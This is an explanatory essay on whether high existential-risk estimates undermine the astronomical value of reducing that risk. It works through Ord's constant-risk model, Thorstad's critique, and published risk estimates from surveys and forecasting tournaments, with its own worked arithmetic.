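# High Existential Risk and the Value of Reducing It: Can Both Claims Hold?

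## The two claims and why they seem to conflict

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that wipes out humanity, or that leaves people alive but permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Many philosophers who write about this risk believe that it is very high and that reducing it is worth astronomically more than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argued that the first belief undermines the second, even though the two seem to fit together, because a species that will probably die out soon anyway has only a short future to save.

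The dispute rests on the idea of expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. This lets us compare a safe, modest benefit with a small chance of an enormous one, which is what reducing existential risk usually offers.

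It also rests on longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Wilkinson gives part of the motivation in *How to neglect the long term*. Whether someone is born in 1960 or 2960 makes no difference to how much their wellbeing matters, so if many more people live between the years 2100 and 100,000 than between 2000 and 2100, far more may be at stake in how we affect the larger group. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue for a strong form of the view on the same grounds, that the expected number of future people is enormous even on cautious estimates and that when a consequence occurs doesn't affect its moral importance.

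### From Parfit's two wars to Bostrom's numbers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes, which the online entry *Derek Parfit* lists as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Someone who counted only deaths would come to the opposite view, because with about eight billion people alive, the second war would kill only some 80 million more than the first (own arithmetic). But survivors of the first war could rebuild, even if it took them centuries, whereas the second would end science and art and prevent any future generations from living.

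An obvious objection is that nobody would be around to be worse off. In a recorded talk, Parfit discussed the principle behind this objection, that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. He thought the principle was deeply mistaken, though not obviously false, and pointed to what our successors could achieve over the next billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

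In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that with very advanced technology, the reachable part of the universe could sustain a vast population of happy people. Every year of delay in getting there therefore means the loss of a great many lives worth living. He still concluded that standard utilitarians should care most about safety, meaning the probability that humanity gets there at all, because extinction would eliminate the whole of a very long future rather than some years of it.

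*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which our own belongs, could contain 10²³ human beings. If an action raises the chance of such a future by one trillionth, the expected gain is a hundred billion lives. That is more than ten times the number of people now alive (own arithmetic), so no programme to save people living today could match it.

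Sittler's paper also circulates, and is cited by later writers, under the name Tom Adamczewski. In it, Sittler diagnoses problems with this style of reasoning, which the philosopher Toby Ord had called the "trivial model". The model multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential, A, by the chance of getting there, 1 − R, where R is the total risk of ever failing. If A is immense, even a tiny cut in R has enormous value. But nobody understands R well. It covers every danger between now and that distant goal, and Sittler warns that it is easy to mistake it for the risk in this century alone. Making this century a little safer need not lower R by nearly as much. The model also assigns no value to partial success, such as humanity lasting a thousand centuries before dying out.

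### The two claims, and why one seems to support the other

*Risk pessimism* is the view that existential risk is very high. For concreteness, Thorstad sets it at 20% a century, close to Ord's published estimate of one in six by 2100. His wording varies. In *High risk, low reward*, pessimism is about the risk in this century. In Thorstad (2022), a forum post titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, it is about the risk per century, which seems to include later centuries. Someone can easily accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the later argument concerns the difference between them.

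The *astronomical value thesis* is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomically high expected value. Thorstad does not put a number on "astronomical", but he is comparing work on existential risk with other serious causes such as global health, poverty and racial injustice, which defenders of the thesis rank far below it. He restricts the claim to the *best* available options out of fairness to his opponents, since it would be easy to show that some badly chosen project falls short.

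People link high existential risk to a high value of reducing it because we usually do more about probable threats than improbable ones. A one-in-five chance of losing everything sounds like a better reason to act than a one-in-a-thousand chance. In the plain-language blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad presents this reasoning as an obvious truth and then says that every word of it is false. If he is right, higher estimates of risk weaken the case for reducing it, so campaigners who publish alarming estimates have been arguing against their own cause, and sceptics who call those estimates exaggerated have been arguing for it.

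### What surviving this century buys

If the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 20%, an action that cuts the risk by a tenth lowers it to 18%. If we assume for simplicity that the catastrophe is extinction, humanity then dies out this century in 18 out of a hundred possible histories instead of 20.

The value of saving those two histories depends on the risk in later centuries. If every later century also carries a 20% risk, an average of 1.6 of the two survive the next century and only about 0.2 survive the next ten. If the risk in later centuries is 0.1% instead, an average of 1.98 survive the next ten (own arithmetic). The action and the danger it reduces are the same in both cases, but the future it saves is much longer when later risk is low.

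The two claims seem to conflict because surviving one catastrophe is worth less when later ones are more likely. If the 20% risk never changes and each century is worth as much as the present one, the action is worth a tenth of the present century's value by Thorstad's calculation. That is a great deal, but it is far less than the hundred billion lives that a much smaller reduction in risk seemed to save under the trivial model.

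On the simplest assumptions, the thesis does no better if the risk is low and stays low. Riley Harris explains why in a *Summary* of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. High risk probably means a short future, so halving this century's risk saves little. If the risk is low, the future is probably long, but halving the risk makes catastrophe only slightly less likely. Ord had already made this point, and Sittler quotes him as saying there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

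The cancellation depends on comparing equal *fractions* of the existing risk, on the thought that halving a 2% risk may be about as hard as halving a 20% one. According to *Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said in a podcast interview that reducing existential risk is worth doing whether risk is high or low, because low risk means a more valuable future to protect, and high risk probably means that people have neglected the problem, so extra effort goes further. This is a fair point about how hard risk is to reduce, but it doesn't affect Thorstad's claim about the benefit of reducing it. It also needs its own evidence, because a risk can be high even though plenty of people are already working on it. And neglect would have to make risk easier to reduce by a very large factor for the same effort to yield astronomical value rather than the value of a tenth of a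 century.

### How the argument developed

Ord, who thinks existential risk deserves far more attention, presented the underlying model in an unpublished report, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). On this model, which he called simple and natural, the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming. He then used it to ask what further assumptions would make the value vast.

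*The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski 2017), quoted above under the name Sittler, built on Ord's report. Adamczewski split the value of the future into the probability of reaching each period, the number of beings alive in it, and the average value of their lives. This let him separate outcomes that the term "existential risk" groups together, such as extinction, never settling space, and a stable global tyranny. He also stated the general rule that the example above illustrates: reducing risk before a given date is worth more when the total risk after that date is lower. The quantitative literature was tiny at this point. When a reader asked in the comments on the paper's forum announcement whether there was any earlier work, the reply named only Ord's report.

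Thorstad (2022) extended the Ord–Adamczewski model and turned it into an objection. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, he argued that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism at best makes no difference to the value of reducing risk and at worst lowers it a good deal. The article version, *High risk, low reward*, followed in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. In both versions, he says that the pessimist's best hope is for risk to fall sharply in the future. He calls that hypothesis "probably false" in the working paper, but in the article he says more cautiously that it is not well supported and that the arguments he examined for it are inconclusive. His evidence supports only the more cautious claim, because finding fault with three arguments for a hypothesis does not show that it is false, and he expressly leaves aside a fourth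 argument, that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period.

Others have since tried to make Ord's original model more flexible. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, for example, builds on it and aims to remove several of its limitations. Ord himself has moved to a more general framework in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of humanity over time as a curve and measures the value of an action by the area between the curves with and without it. This puts preventing extinction and improving the future in other ways on the same scale.

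### Arguing from the opponents' premises

Critics could already resist the astronomical value thesis in several ways. They could reject expected value as a guide when the probabilities are tiny, or hold that benefits count for less merely because they come later. They could also deny that it is good to bring more happy people into existence, which would remove most of Bostrom's astronomical sum. These replies are all weak in the same way, because the people who defend the thesis mostly reject them from the start.

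Thorstad therefore grants his opponents' ethical assumptions, including expected value theory and the view that consequences determine how good an action is. His argument is also compatible with totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so each additional happy life makes the world better. He aims to "meet the pessimist on her own turf", so he grants the 20% risk as well. His models give less weight to far-off value only because humanity may not survive to enjoy it.

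This makes the objection hard to dismiss, and it also limits what the objection can establish. Nothing in it shows that reducing existential risk is a waste of money. Thorstad allows that some projects may pay for themselves through their benefits to people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. Nor does the argument say which of the two claims has to go. A person can keep the astronomical value thesis and give up pessimism, or keep pessimism and settle for a more modest value. A person who wants both needs a further premise about the future, and four candidates recur in the literature:

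- **Fast growth in value.** If later centuries are worth far more than this one, even a poor chance of reaching them may be worth a great deal.
- **Lasting reductions.** An action taken now, such as founding a durable institution, might lower the risk in many later centuries as well as in this one.
- **Falling risk.** On the *time of perils hypothesis*, existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period, so getting through that period would open up a very long future.
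- **Uncertainty among models.** Someone who merely gives some credence to a very long future, as the philosopher Nick Beckstead did when he put the chance of humanity surviving a billion years at 1% or more, may find that this possibility dominates the whole calculation.

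## Choosing a risk estimate

The first input to the calculation is a number for the risk, and published numbers run from about 1% to 50%. People who give different numbers sometimes disagree about the danger, but often they are answering different questions. Four checks help to tell which:

- Which event does the figure cover? It might be extinction, any existential catastrophe, or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild.
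- Over what period? A 10% risk in ten years is a far higher rate than 10% in a hundred.
- From one cause, or from all of them?
- Does it cover later centuries as well as this one?

The check on later centuries matters most for Thorstad's argument.

### Ord, Rees and the Oxford conference

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad illustrates pessimism with Ord's estimate of one in six, astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of 50%, and a median estimate of 19% from a 2008 conference.

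Ord's estimate of one in six, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), covers existential catastrophe in the full sense and from every cause. More than half of that risk comes from unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, which he puts at about 10%. He gives engineered pathogens about 3% and nuclear war 0.1%. A reader who accepted his other figures but thought the risk from AI negligible would put the total at about 7% (own arithmetic). Thorstad gives the period as "by 2100", whereas Ord's figures by cause run from 2021 to 2120. A one-in-six risk over the 80 years to 2100 is about 20% a century, but over a full hundred years it is 17% (own arithmetic).

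*xrisk questions*, a data file of published estimates, quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". It also notes that his estimate of one in six already assumes people will start to take these risks more seriously. That figure therefore reflects some of the benefit of future safety work, and his estimate for a world that carries on as usual would be higher.

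Rees's 50% is his estimate of the chance that civilisation will collapse by 2100. Civilisation could collapse without killing everyone, and the survivors might rebuild, as in the first of Parfit's two wars. To get from Rees's figure to an existential risk, we would need to know how often a collapse is permanent. If one collapse in ten were permanent, his 50% would contribute 5% to existential risk (own arithmetic). Thorstad labels the figure correctly but wrongly lists it among "alarmingly high estimates of current existential risk".

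The 19% comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), which summarises an informal survey of participants at a conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For extinction, the medians were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05% for the worst natural one. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%. Extinction is narrower than Ord's existential catastrophe, which also includes futures in which people survive but lose their potential.

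Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried than most.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more careful method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They exchanged arguments and could earn bonuses for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

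The experts' 20% is for a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Most such disasters would leave billions alive, so this figure doesn't support Thorstad's 20%. The 6% for extinction is the closest to an estimate of existential risk, though it leaves out permanent losses short of extinction.

The totals also hide disagreements about causes. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that the experts gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, more than five times Ord's figure for nuclear existential catastrophe of any kind. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, far below Ord's 10%.

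Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. In a separate survey of the public, answers were about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied in the comments that this probably affected tournament participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could greatly change a 1% estimate. The choice of experts also matters. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

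The two groups' track records so far can't settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers had become known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They gave AI systems only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. But across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

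### Recent surveys about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers, given in May and June 2026, to questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts that chance at 10%, and the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. These estimates are conditional, so an overall figure also requires a probability for each scenario. They cover the same broad event as the tournament's 20%, so they give only an upper bound on the risk of extinction.

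AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks a question closer to existential risk. It asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of about 18% for that round. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis used 1,580 of the responses. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

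This question has no end date, so a researcher who answers 10% is giving the chance that AI *ever* causes such an outcome, not a rate per century. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that some respondents receive a version limited to the next hundred years, and that every version had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. These similar medians suggest that most of the danger falls within a hundred years, which would leave little for later centuries. A constant 10% risk from AI in every century would instead compound to 65% over ten centuries (own arithmetic).

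Risk estimates depend on who is asked, even when the question is almost the same. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event. The study attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend, though the audience's question also specified "unimpeded" AI advances and was asked more than two years later.

Individual predictions need the same checks. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The article's summary shortens the period to "this decade", which would leave just over three years. Hubinger's estimate covers only one cause of extinction. Repeating it ten times to get a rate per century would be a mistake, because he was talking about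 the systems that companies are building now.

Even an estimate of "extinction" risk can include outcomes that many people survive. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* collects forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, whose users in September 2023 gave AI a 3.39% chance of causing "(near) extinction" by 2100. The definition requires the population to fall by at least 95%, which could leave about 400 million people alive (own arithmetic). "Catastrophic" is an even looser term. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. If those outcomes were existential and the risks independent, the total would be at least 71% (own arithmetic), far above the estimates AI researchers give when asked directly about extinction and disempowerment.

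### What survival so far tells us

For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, humanity's long survival is better evidence than opinion. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and natural risk has probably stayed roughly constant. If it had been as high as one in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% a century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a million (own arithmetic). The true rate is therefore very probably lower.

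One worry about this argument is that only survivors can make it. However high the risk had been, anyone looking back would find that their own species had survived. The geological record helps a little, because it shows how often large impacts and eruptions happen, whether or not anyone survives them.

We can learn almost nothing about human-made dangers from the same reasoning. Only 81 years have passed since the first nuclear weapons, and even with a 20% risk per century we would have had an 83% chance of surviving this long (own arithmetic). So our survival so far is compatible with pessimism, provided nearly all of the risk is human-made.

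### Converting annual rates

Economists usually state extinction risk per year. If the annual risk is *a*, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰, since humanity has to survive each of the hundred years. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year, which comes to about 9.5% a century. Thorstad's 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, more than twice Stern's rate (own arithmetic).

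Stern used the number to discount future costs and benefits, because there may be nobody alive to experience them. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum discussion, describes it as an upper-bound modelling assumption. It shouldn't count as another expert's estimate of the danger.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post critical of Thorstad, reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. On his view, the rate is at most 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century. Applying Stern's rate over longer periods gives some support for a lower one. By the post's calculations, at 0.1% a year humanity has a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. At 0.01%, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37% (own arithmetic).

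The post treats Stern's long-run figures as much too gloomy, but 9.5% for the next century as reasonable. Someone with both intuitions doesn't need Ng's lower rate, because they can accept 0.1% a year for now and deny that it stays the same for thousands of years.

### This century or every century?

Thorstad's two definitions of pessimism differ on this point. In the 2022 forum post, which uses the per-century definition, he cites Ord's one in six and the 2008 survey's 19% as examples. A commenter objected that these are estimates for this century, and doubted that the people who gave them believe the risk in every century is about 20% if no catastrophe has happened before then.

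Thorstad replied that the commenter had found "the terminological bane of my existence". He accepted that his wording suggested high risk in all centuries, or at least failed to rule it out. Taken literally, that wording would make pessimism incompatible with the time of perils hypothesis, which he said many pessimists hold. In a first draft, he had defined pessimism as a view about this century only, but he then had to keep repeating that his models also assumed constant risk, which made the paper clunky and gave away its solution. Readers had complained about both versions, and he asked for a better idea. The commenter suggested presenting lasting high risk as a hypothesis that someone might hold, without attributing it to Ord or anyone else he had cited.

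In the 2023 article, Thorstad went back to the first draft's definition and listed constant risk separately among the assumptions of his basic model. This is more accurate, but it means the published estimates are not enough to establish the conflict with the astronomical value thesis. They support, at most, a high risk this century, and the conflict arises only if the risk stays high afterwards. None of the surveys or tournaments above included a question about whether it would.

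Even without evidence that the risk will change, assuming a constant 20% per century is a strong claim about the future, since it gives humanity only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries (own arithmetic). Some dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, recur for as long as we are exposed to them. Others may be dangers we face only once, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as one of these. However, a lack of estimates for later centuries doesn't show that they will be safe.

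Ord, at least, clearly doesn't expect a constant risk. In *The Precipice*, he also gives humanity about a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. Combined with his one-in-six risk for the first hundred years, this implies a 60% chance that humanity, if it avoids catastrophe for that long, never suffers one. With a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall below 50% after four centuries and keep falling towards zero (own arithmetic).

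## Valuing a reduction when risk stays constant

The simplest way to value a cut in existential risk is to assume that the risk is the same in every century. Ord's model, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model in *High risk, low reward*, does this. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every century of human life has the same value, v, which is the value of the present century.
- Every century carries the same risk, r, of existential catastrophe, given that humanity has survived to its start.
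- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Thorstad admits that these assumptions are restrictive. They are useful as a baseline because anyone who thinks the constant-risk model undervalues safety can say which assumption they would change and work out how much the change matters.

### The value of the whole future

The model counts a century's value only if humanity survives that century. If the risk is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, so this century contributes 0.8v to the expected value of the future. The chance of surviving the next century as well is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so that century contributes 0.64v. The one after contributes 0.512v, and so on without end:

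V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is smaller than the one before by the same factor, so the sum is finite even though the series never stops. To find it, notice that if humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces a future exactly like the one it faced before, worth V again. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), and solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At 20% risk, the whole future of humanity is worth 4v, or four times the present century. At 0.1% risk, it is worth 999v.

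Most of this value comes early. At 20% risk, about half of it falls within the first three centuries and nearly nine tenths within the first ten (own arithmetic). At 1% risk, half falls within the first 69 centuries, by Sittler's formula. Sittler attributes this half to futures that last 69 centuries or less, but his sum covers the first 69 centuries of every future, including much longer ones. He is still right that unless the risk is extremely low, the "long-term future" in this model means hundreds of thousands of years, or at most millions, not billions.

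### The value of cutting this century's risk

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in every later century at 20%. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century, worth v, and a future worth 4v, for a total of 5v. The action raises the chance of getting that 5v from 80% to 82%, which raises the expected value from 4v to 4.1v, so the action is worth 0.1v.

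The general case works in the same way. Surviving this century is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. A relative reduction of f raises the chance of survival by fr. Multiplying the two gives

fr × v/r = fv

On this model, the value of a relative reduction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether that risk is 20%, 2% or 0.1%.

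Since f cannot exceed 1, even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v. If the risk were one in a million per century, the future would be worth nearly a million times v, but removing this century's risk would still add only v (own arithmetic). In Thorstad's example, an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth is worth one trillionth of v. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

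Under the trivial model, raising the chance of surviving this century by one trillionth was worth a hundred billion lives. Under the constant-risk model, with a 20% risk each century, the same increase is worth about four years of one person's life (own arithmetic), because if humanity survives this century, it faces the same risk in the next.

Part of this calculation still works when later centuries differ from this one. Whatever the future holds, its expected value V is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of doing so. Surviving must therefore be worth V/(1 − r), and an action that raises the chance of survival by fr must be worth

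V × fr/(1 − r)

*High risk, low reward* derives this rule in an appendix, for a case in which the value of a century grows with the cube of time, but the reasoning only requires that the action not change the risk or value of later centuries. For a cut from 20% to 18%, the fraction is 0.02/0.8, so the action is worth one fortieth of the whole future. For the action to be worth a million v, the whole future would have to be worth 40 million v (own arithmetic). A pessimist who wants to keep the astronomical value thesis for such actions therefore needs a reason to think that V is enormous despite a 20% risk this century.

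### Why the level of risk cancels

The table shows what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk achieves at four levels of risk (own arithmetic).

| Risk per century | Percentage points removed | Value of surviving this century | Value of the cut | Part gained this century | Part gained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2v | 0.1v | 0.05v | 0.05v |
| 20% | 2 | 5v | 0.1v | 0.02v | 0.08v |
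| 2% | 0.2 | 50v | 0.1v | 0.002v | 0.098v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000v | 0.1v | 0.0001v | 0.0999v |

When the risk is ten times higher, cutting it by a tenth prevents ten times as many catastrophes, but each one prevented saves a future worth a tenth as much, so the value of the cut is the same.

These two effects come from the risk in different periods. This century's risk determines how many catastrophes the cut averts, while later centuries' risk determines how much each one is worth averting. Sittler uses separate symbols for the two risks before setting them equal. If this century's risk were 20% and every later century's were 10%, surviving this century would be worth 10v and the same cut would be worth 0.2v (own arithmetic). So pessimism about this century, taken alone, makes a relative reduction more valuable, and pessimism about later centuries makes it less valuable. The effects cancel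 exactly only because the model uses a single number for both risks, so the value of a reduction depends heavily on whether risk will fall, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts.

### Benefits now and later

The last two columns of the table divide the benefit between this century and later ones. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% makes humanity two percentage points more likely to survive this century, which adds 0.02v to the century's expected value. The other 0.08v comes from later centuries. In general, the benefit fv splits into frv for this century and f(1 − r)v for later ones, so this century's share is r (own arithmetic). This share is a fifth at 20% risk and a thousandth at 0.1%.

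Pessimism therefore leaves the total unchanged but moves the benefit towards the present. This partly supports the intuition that we should do more about larger risks. For someone who cares only about this century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 200 times as much as cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth (own arithmetic). Pessimists can use this to recommend safety work to people who reject longtermism. But this is an ordinary case for saving lives, so they would have to compare their projects with other ways of saving lives.

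How the gain divides between this century and later ones depends on when in a century catastrophes strike. In the model, a century that ends in catastrophe is worth nothing, as if the catastrophe always came on the first day. If it came halfway through on average, a cut from 20% to 18% would add 0.01v this century and 0.09v later. If it always came on the last day, the whole 0.1v would come later. The total gain is 0.1v in all three cases, even though the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v and then to 5v (own arithmetic).

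This also explains a discrepancy in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities. The report gives the value of the future as v/r in one equation and as v(1 − r)/r in a table of results. The second expression is correct for the model as the report defines it, while the first would be correct if catastrophes came only at the end of a period.

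### Relative and absolute reductions

Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 2% risk removes only one. Thorstad considers the objection that comparing the two is unfair because the first is probably harder. Perhaps we should compare equal absolute reductions instead, such as from 20% to 19% and from 2% to 1%.

Absolute reductions make things worse for the pessimist because they are worth less when risk is higher. An absolute reduction of d raises the chance of surviving this century by d, and surviving is worth v/r, so the reduction is worth dv/r. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while taking one off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v (own arithmetic). Thorstad compares risks of 20% and 0.2% and finds that the same absolute reduction is worth a hundred times more at the lower risk.

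The two formulas give the same value for any particular action. For example, a cut from 20% to 18% is a relative reduction of 0.1 and an absolute reduction of 0.02, and its value is 0.1v under both formulas. They differ only in how the action's value would change if the risk were higher or lower, because fv holds fixed the fraction of the risk that the action removes, while dv/r holds fixed the number of percentage points.

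An absolute reduction cannot be larger than the risk itself, so its value cannot exceed v either. Sittler says that if the risk were constant at 1%, halving it this century would add fifty centuries to humanity's expected duration. But halving a 1% risk removes half a percentage point, which adds half a century. He seems to have multiplied by 50 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk. His next calculation uses relative reductions and correctly gives half a century. He attributes the fall between the two figures to diminishing returns, but at a risk of 1% it comes entirely from correcting the mistake (own arithmetic).

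Diminishing returns are still a good reason to think in relative terms. According to Sittler, Ord expected each percentage point of risk to be much harder to remove when only a few were left. Halving this century's risk might require people to give up new technologies or accept much stronger security or surveillance. Ord thought an extra half-century of expected survival would be very valuable, but not out of proportion to that difficulty. Muñoz Morán keeps relative reductions for the same reason. Neither Sittler nor Muñoz Morán supports the assumption with data on how hard it is to reduce risk at different levels, so it is only a reasonable guess.

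The assumption that a project removes a fixed fraction of the risk also suits some projects better than others. A treaty body that makes governments more careful about every dangerous technology might remove a similar fraction whether the risk is high or low. But another project might prevent, for this century only, one cause of extinction that has a 1% chance of happening. If the causes are independent, this project removes close to one percentage point of risk however large the *background risk* (the risk from all other causes). It would be worth about 0.5v if the total risk were 2% a century, but only about 0.04v if the total were 20% (own arithmetic). The absolute formula is a better guide for such narrow projects, and a high background risk makes them much less valuable.

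If high risk is a sign of neglect, as Ord suggested, the same effort might remove a larger *fraction* of a high risk than of a low one. Suppose a programme could halve a 20% risk but cut a 2% risk by only a twentieth. It would be worth 0.5v in the more dangerous world and 0.05v in the safer one (own arithmetic). But however easy risk is to reduce, a programme that reduces only this century's risk can never be worth more than v.

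### Reductions that last

The obvious reply is that safety work may have effects that last longer than a century. Sittler reports several of Ord's examples: what people learned about arms control from nuclear weapons might help with later dangers, research on the idea of existential risk should help future generations decide which risks to tackle first, and stable institutions could deal with risks as they arise.

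Suppose first that an action removes all existential risk for N centuries, after which the old risk returns. Humanity gets N safe centuries and then faces the usual future, so the action is worth Nv, whatever the original risk. At 20% risk, ten safe centuries would raise the value of the future from 4v to 14v (own arithmetic). Thorstad says that Nv is not significantly more than the value of cutting risk in this century alone. That is fair if N is a handful of centuries, but Nv grows with N without limit. A gain of a million v would require a million centuries of safety, or 100 million years, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will stand, or leave successors, even millions of years from now.

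A partial reduction might be easier to sustain. If an action cuts the risk by a fraction f in this century and every later one, the per-century risk falls permanently from r to (1 − f)r. Putting the new risk into the formula for the whole future and subtracting the old value gives a gain of

(v/r) × f/(1 − f)

A permanent 10% cut lowers the risk from 20% to 18% and is worth 5/9 of v, less than six times the value of the same cut in this century alone. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and is worth 45v.

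The permanent 10% cut is worth so little because reducing risk in the distant future only helps if humanity survives until then. At 20% risk, the cut is worth 0.18v if it lasts two centuries, 0.35v if it lasts five and 0.48v if it lasts ten. Ten centuries therefore provide 86% of the value of a permanent cut. At 0.1% risk, the same cut is worth about 1v over ten centuries and 111v if permanent (own arithmetic). Pessimists therefore have much less to gain from making safety measures last, which is a problem if durable institutions were supposed to reconcile their two beliefs.

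Muñoz Morán finds the same pattern in a year-by-year model, valuing an action that removes a ten-thousandth of the risk and varying its *persistence*, the length of time for which the risk stays lower. With constant value and an annual risk equivalent to about 20% a century, raising persistence from 5 to 50 years makes the action about nine times as valuable. Raising it from 50 to 500 years multiplies the value by about six, and raising it from 500 to 2,000 years adds less than 50%.

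Muñoz Morán suggests that few real reductions in risk last more than 50 years, partly because political and technological change erodes them. The report acknowledges that this is a guess, and one of its examples, a physical shield against asteroids, might work for thousands of years. But if the guess is right for most actions, the basic model overstates how long their effects last by assuming a whole century. A one-tenth cut in a 20% risk that lasts for only 50 years is worth about 0.05v, half the usual figure (own arithmetic).

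Muñoz Morán's other reason for doubting long persistence is that someone else would probably have done something similar eventually. According to Sittler, Ord made the related point that if reducing extinction risk is clearly worthwhile, people may eventually realise this and start doing it systematically, whatever we do now. Sittler thinks this strengthens the case for reducing risk this century, and he is right that surviving this century is more valuable if later ones are safer. But it also weakens the case for crediting today's actions with reductions centuries from now, since those reductions would have happened anyway.

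When a reduction is permanent, each further step of the same size is worth more than the last. Starting from a 20% risk, the first 10% cut adds 5/9 of v, while going from an 80% cut to a 90% cut adds 25v. A 99% cut is worth 495v, and a 99.99% cut nearly 50,000v (own arithmetic). Values of this size might begin to look astronomical, but a permanent 99.99% cut would leave a risk of only 0.002% a century, so anyone who expects to achieve it is no longer a pessimist about later centuries.

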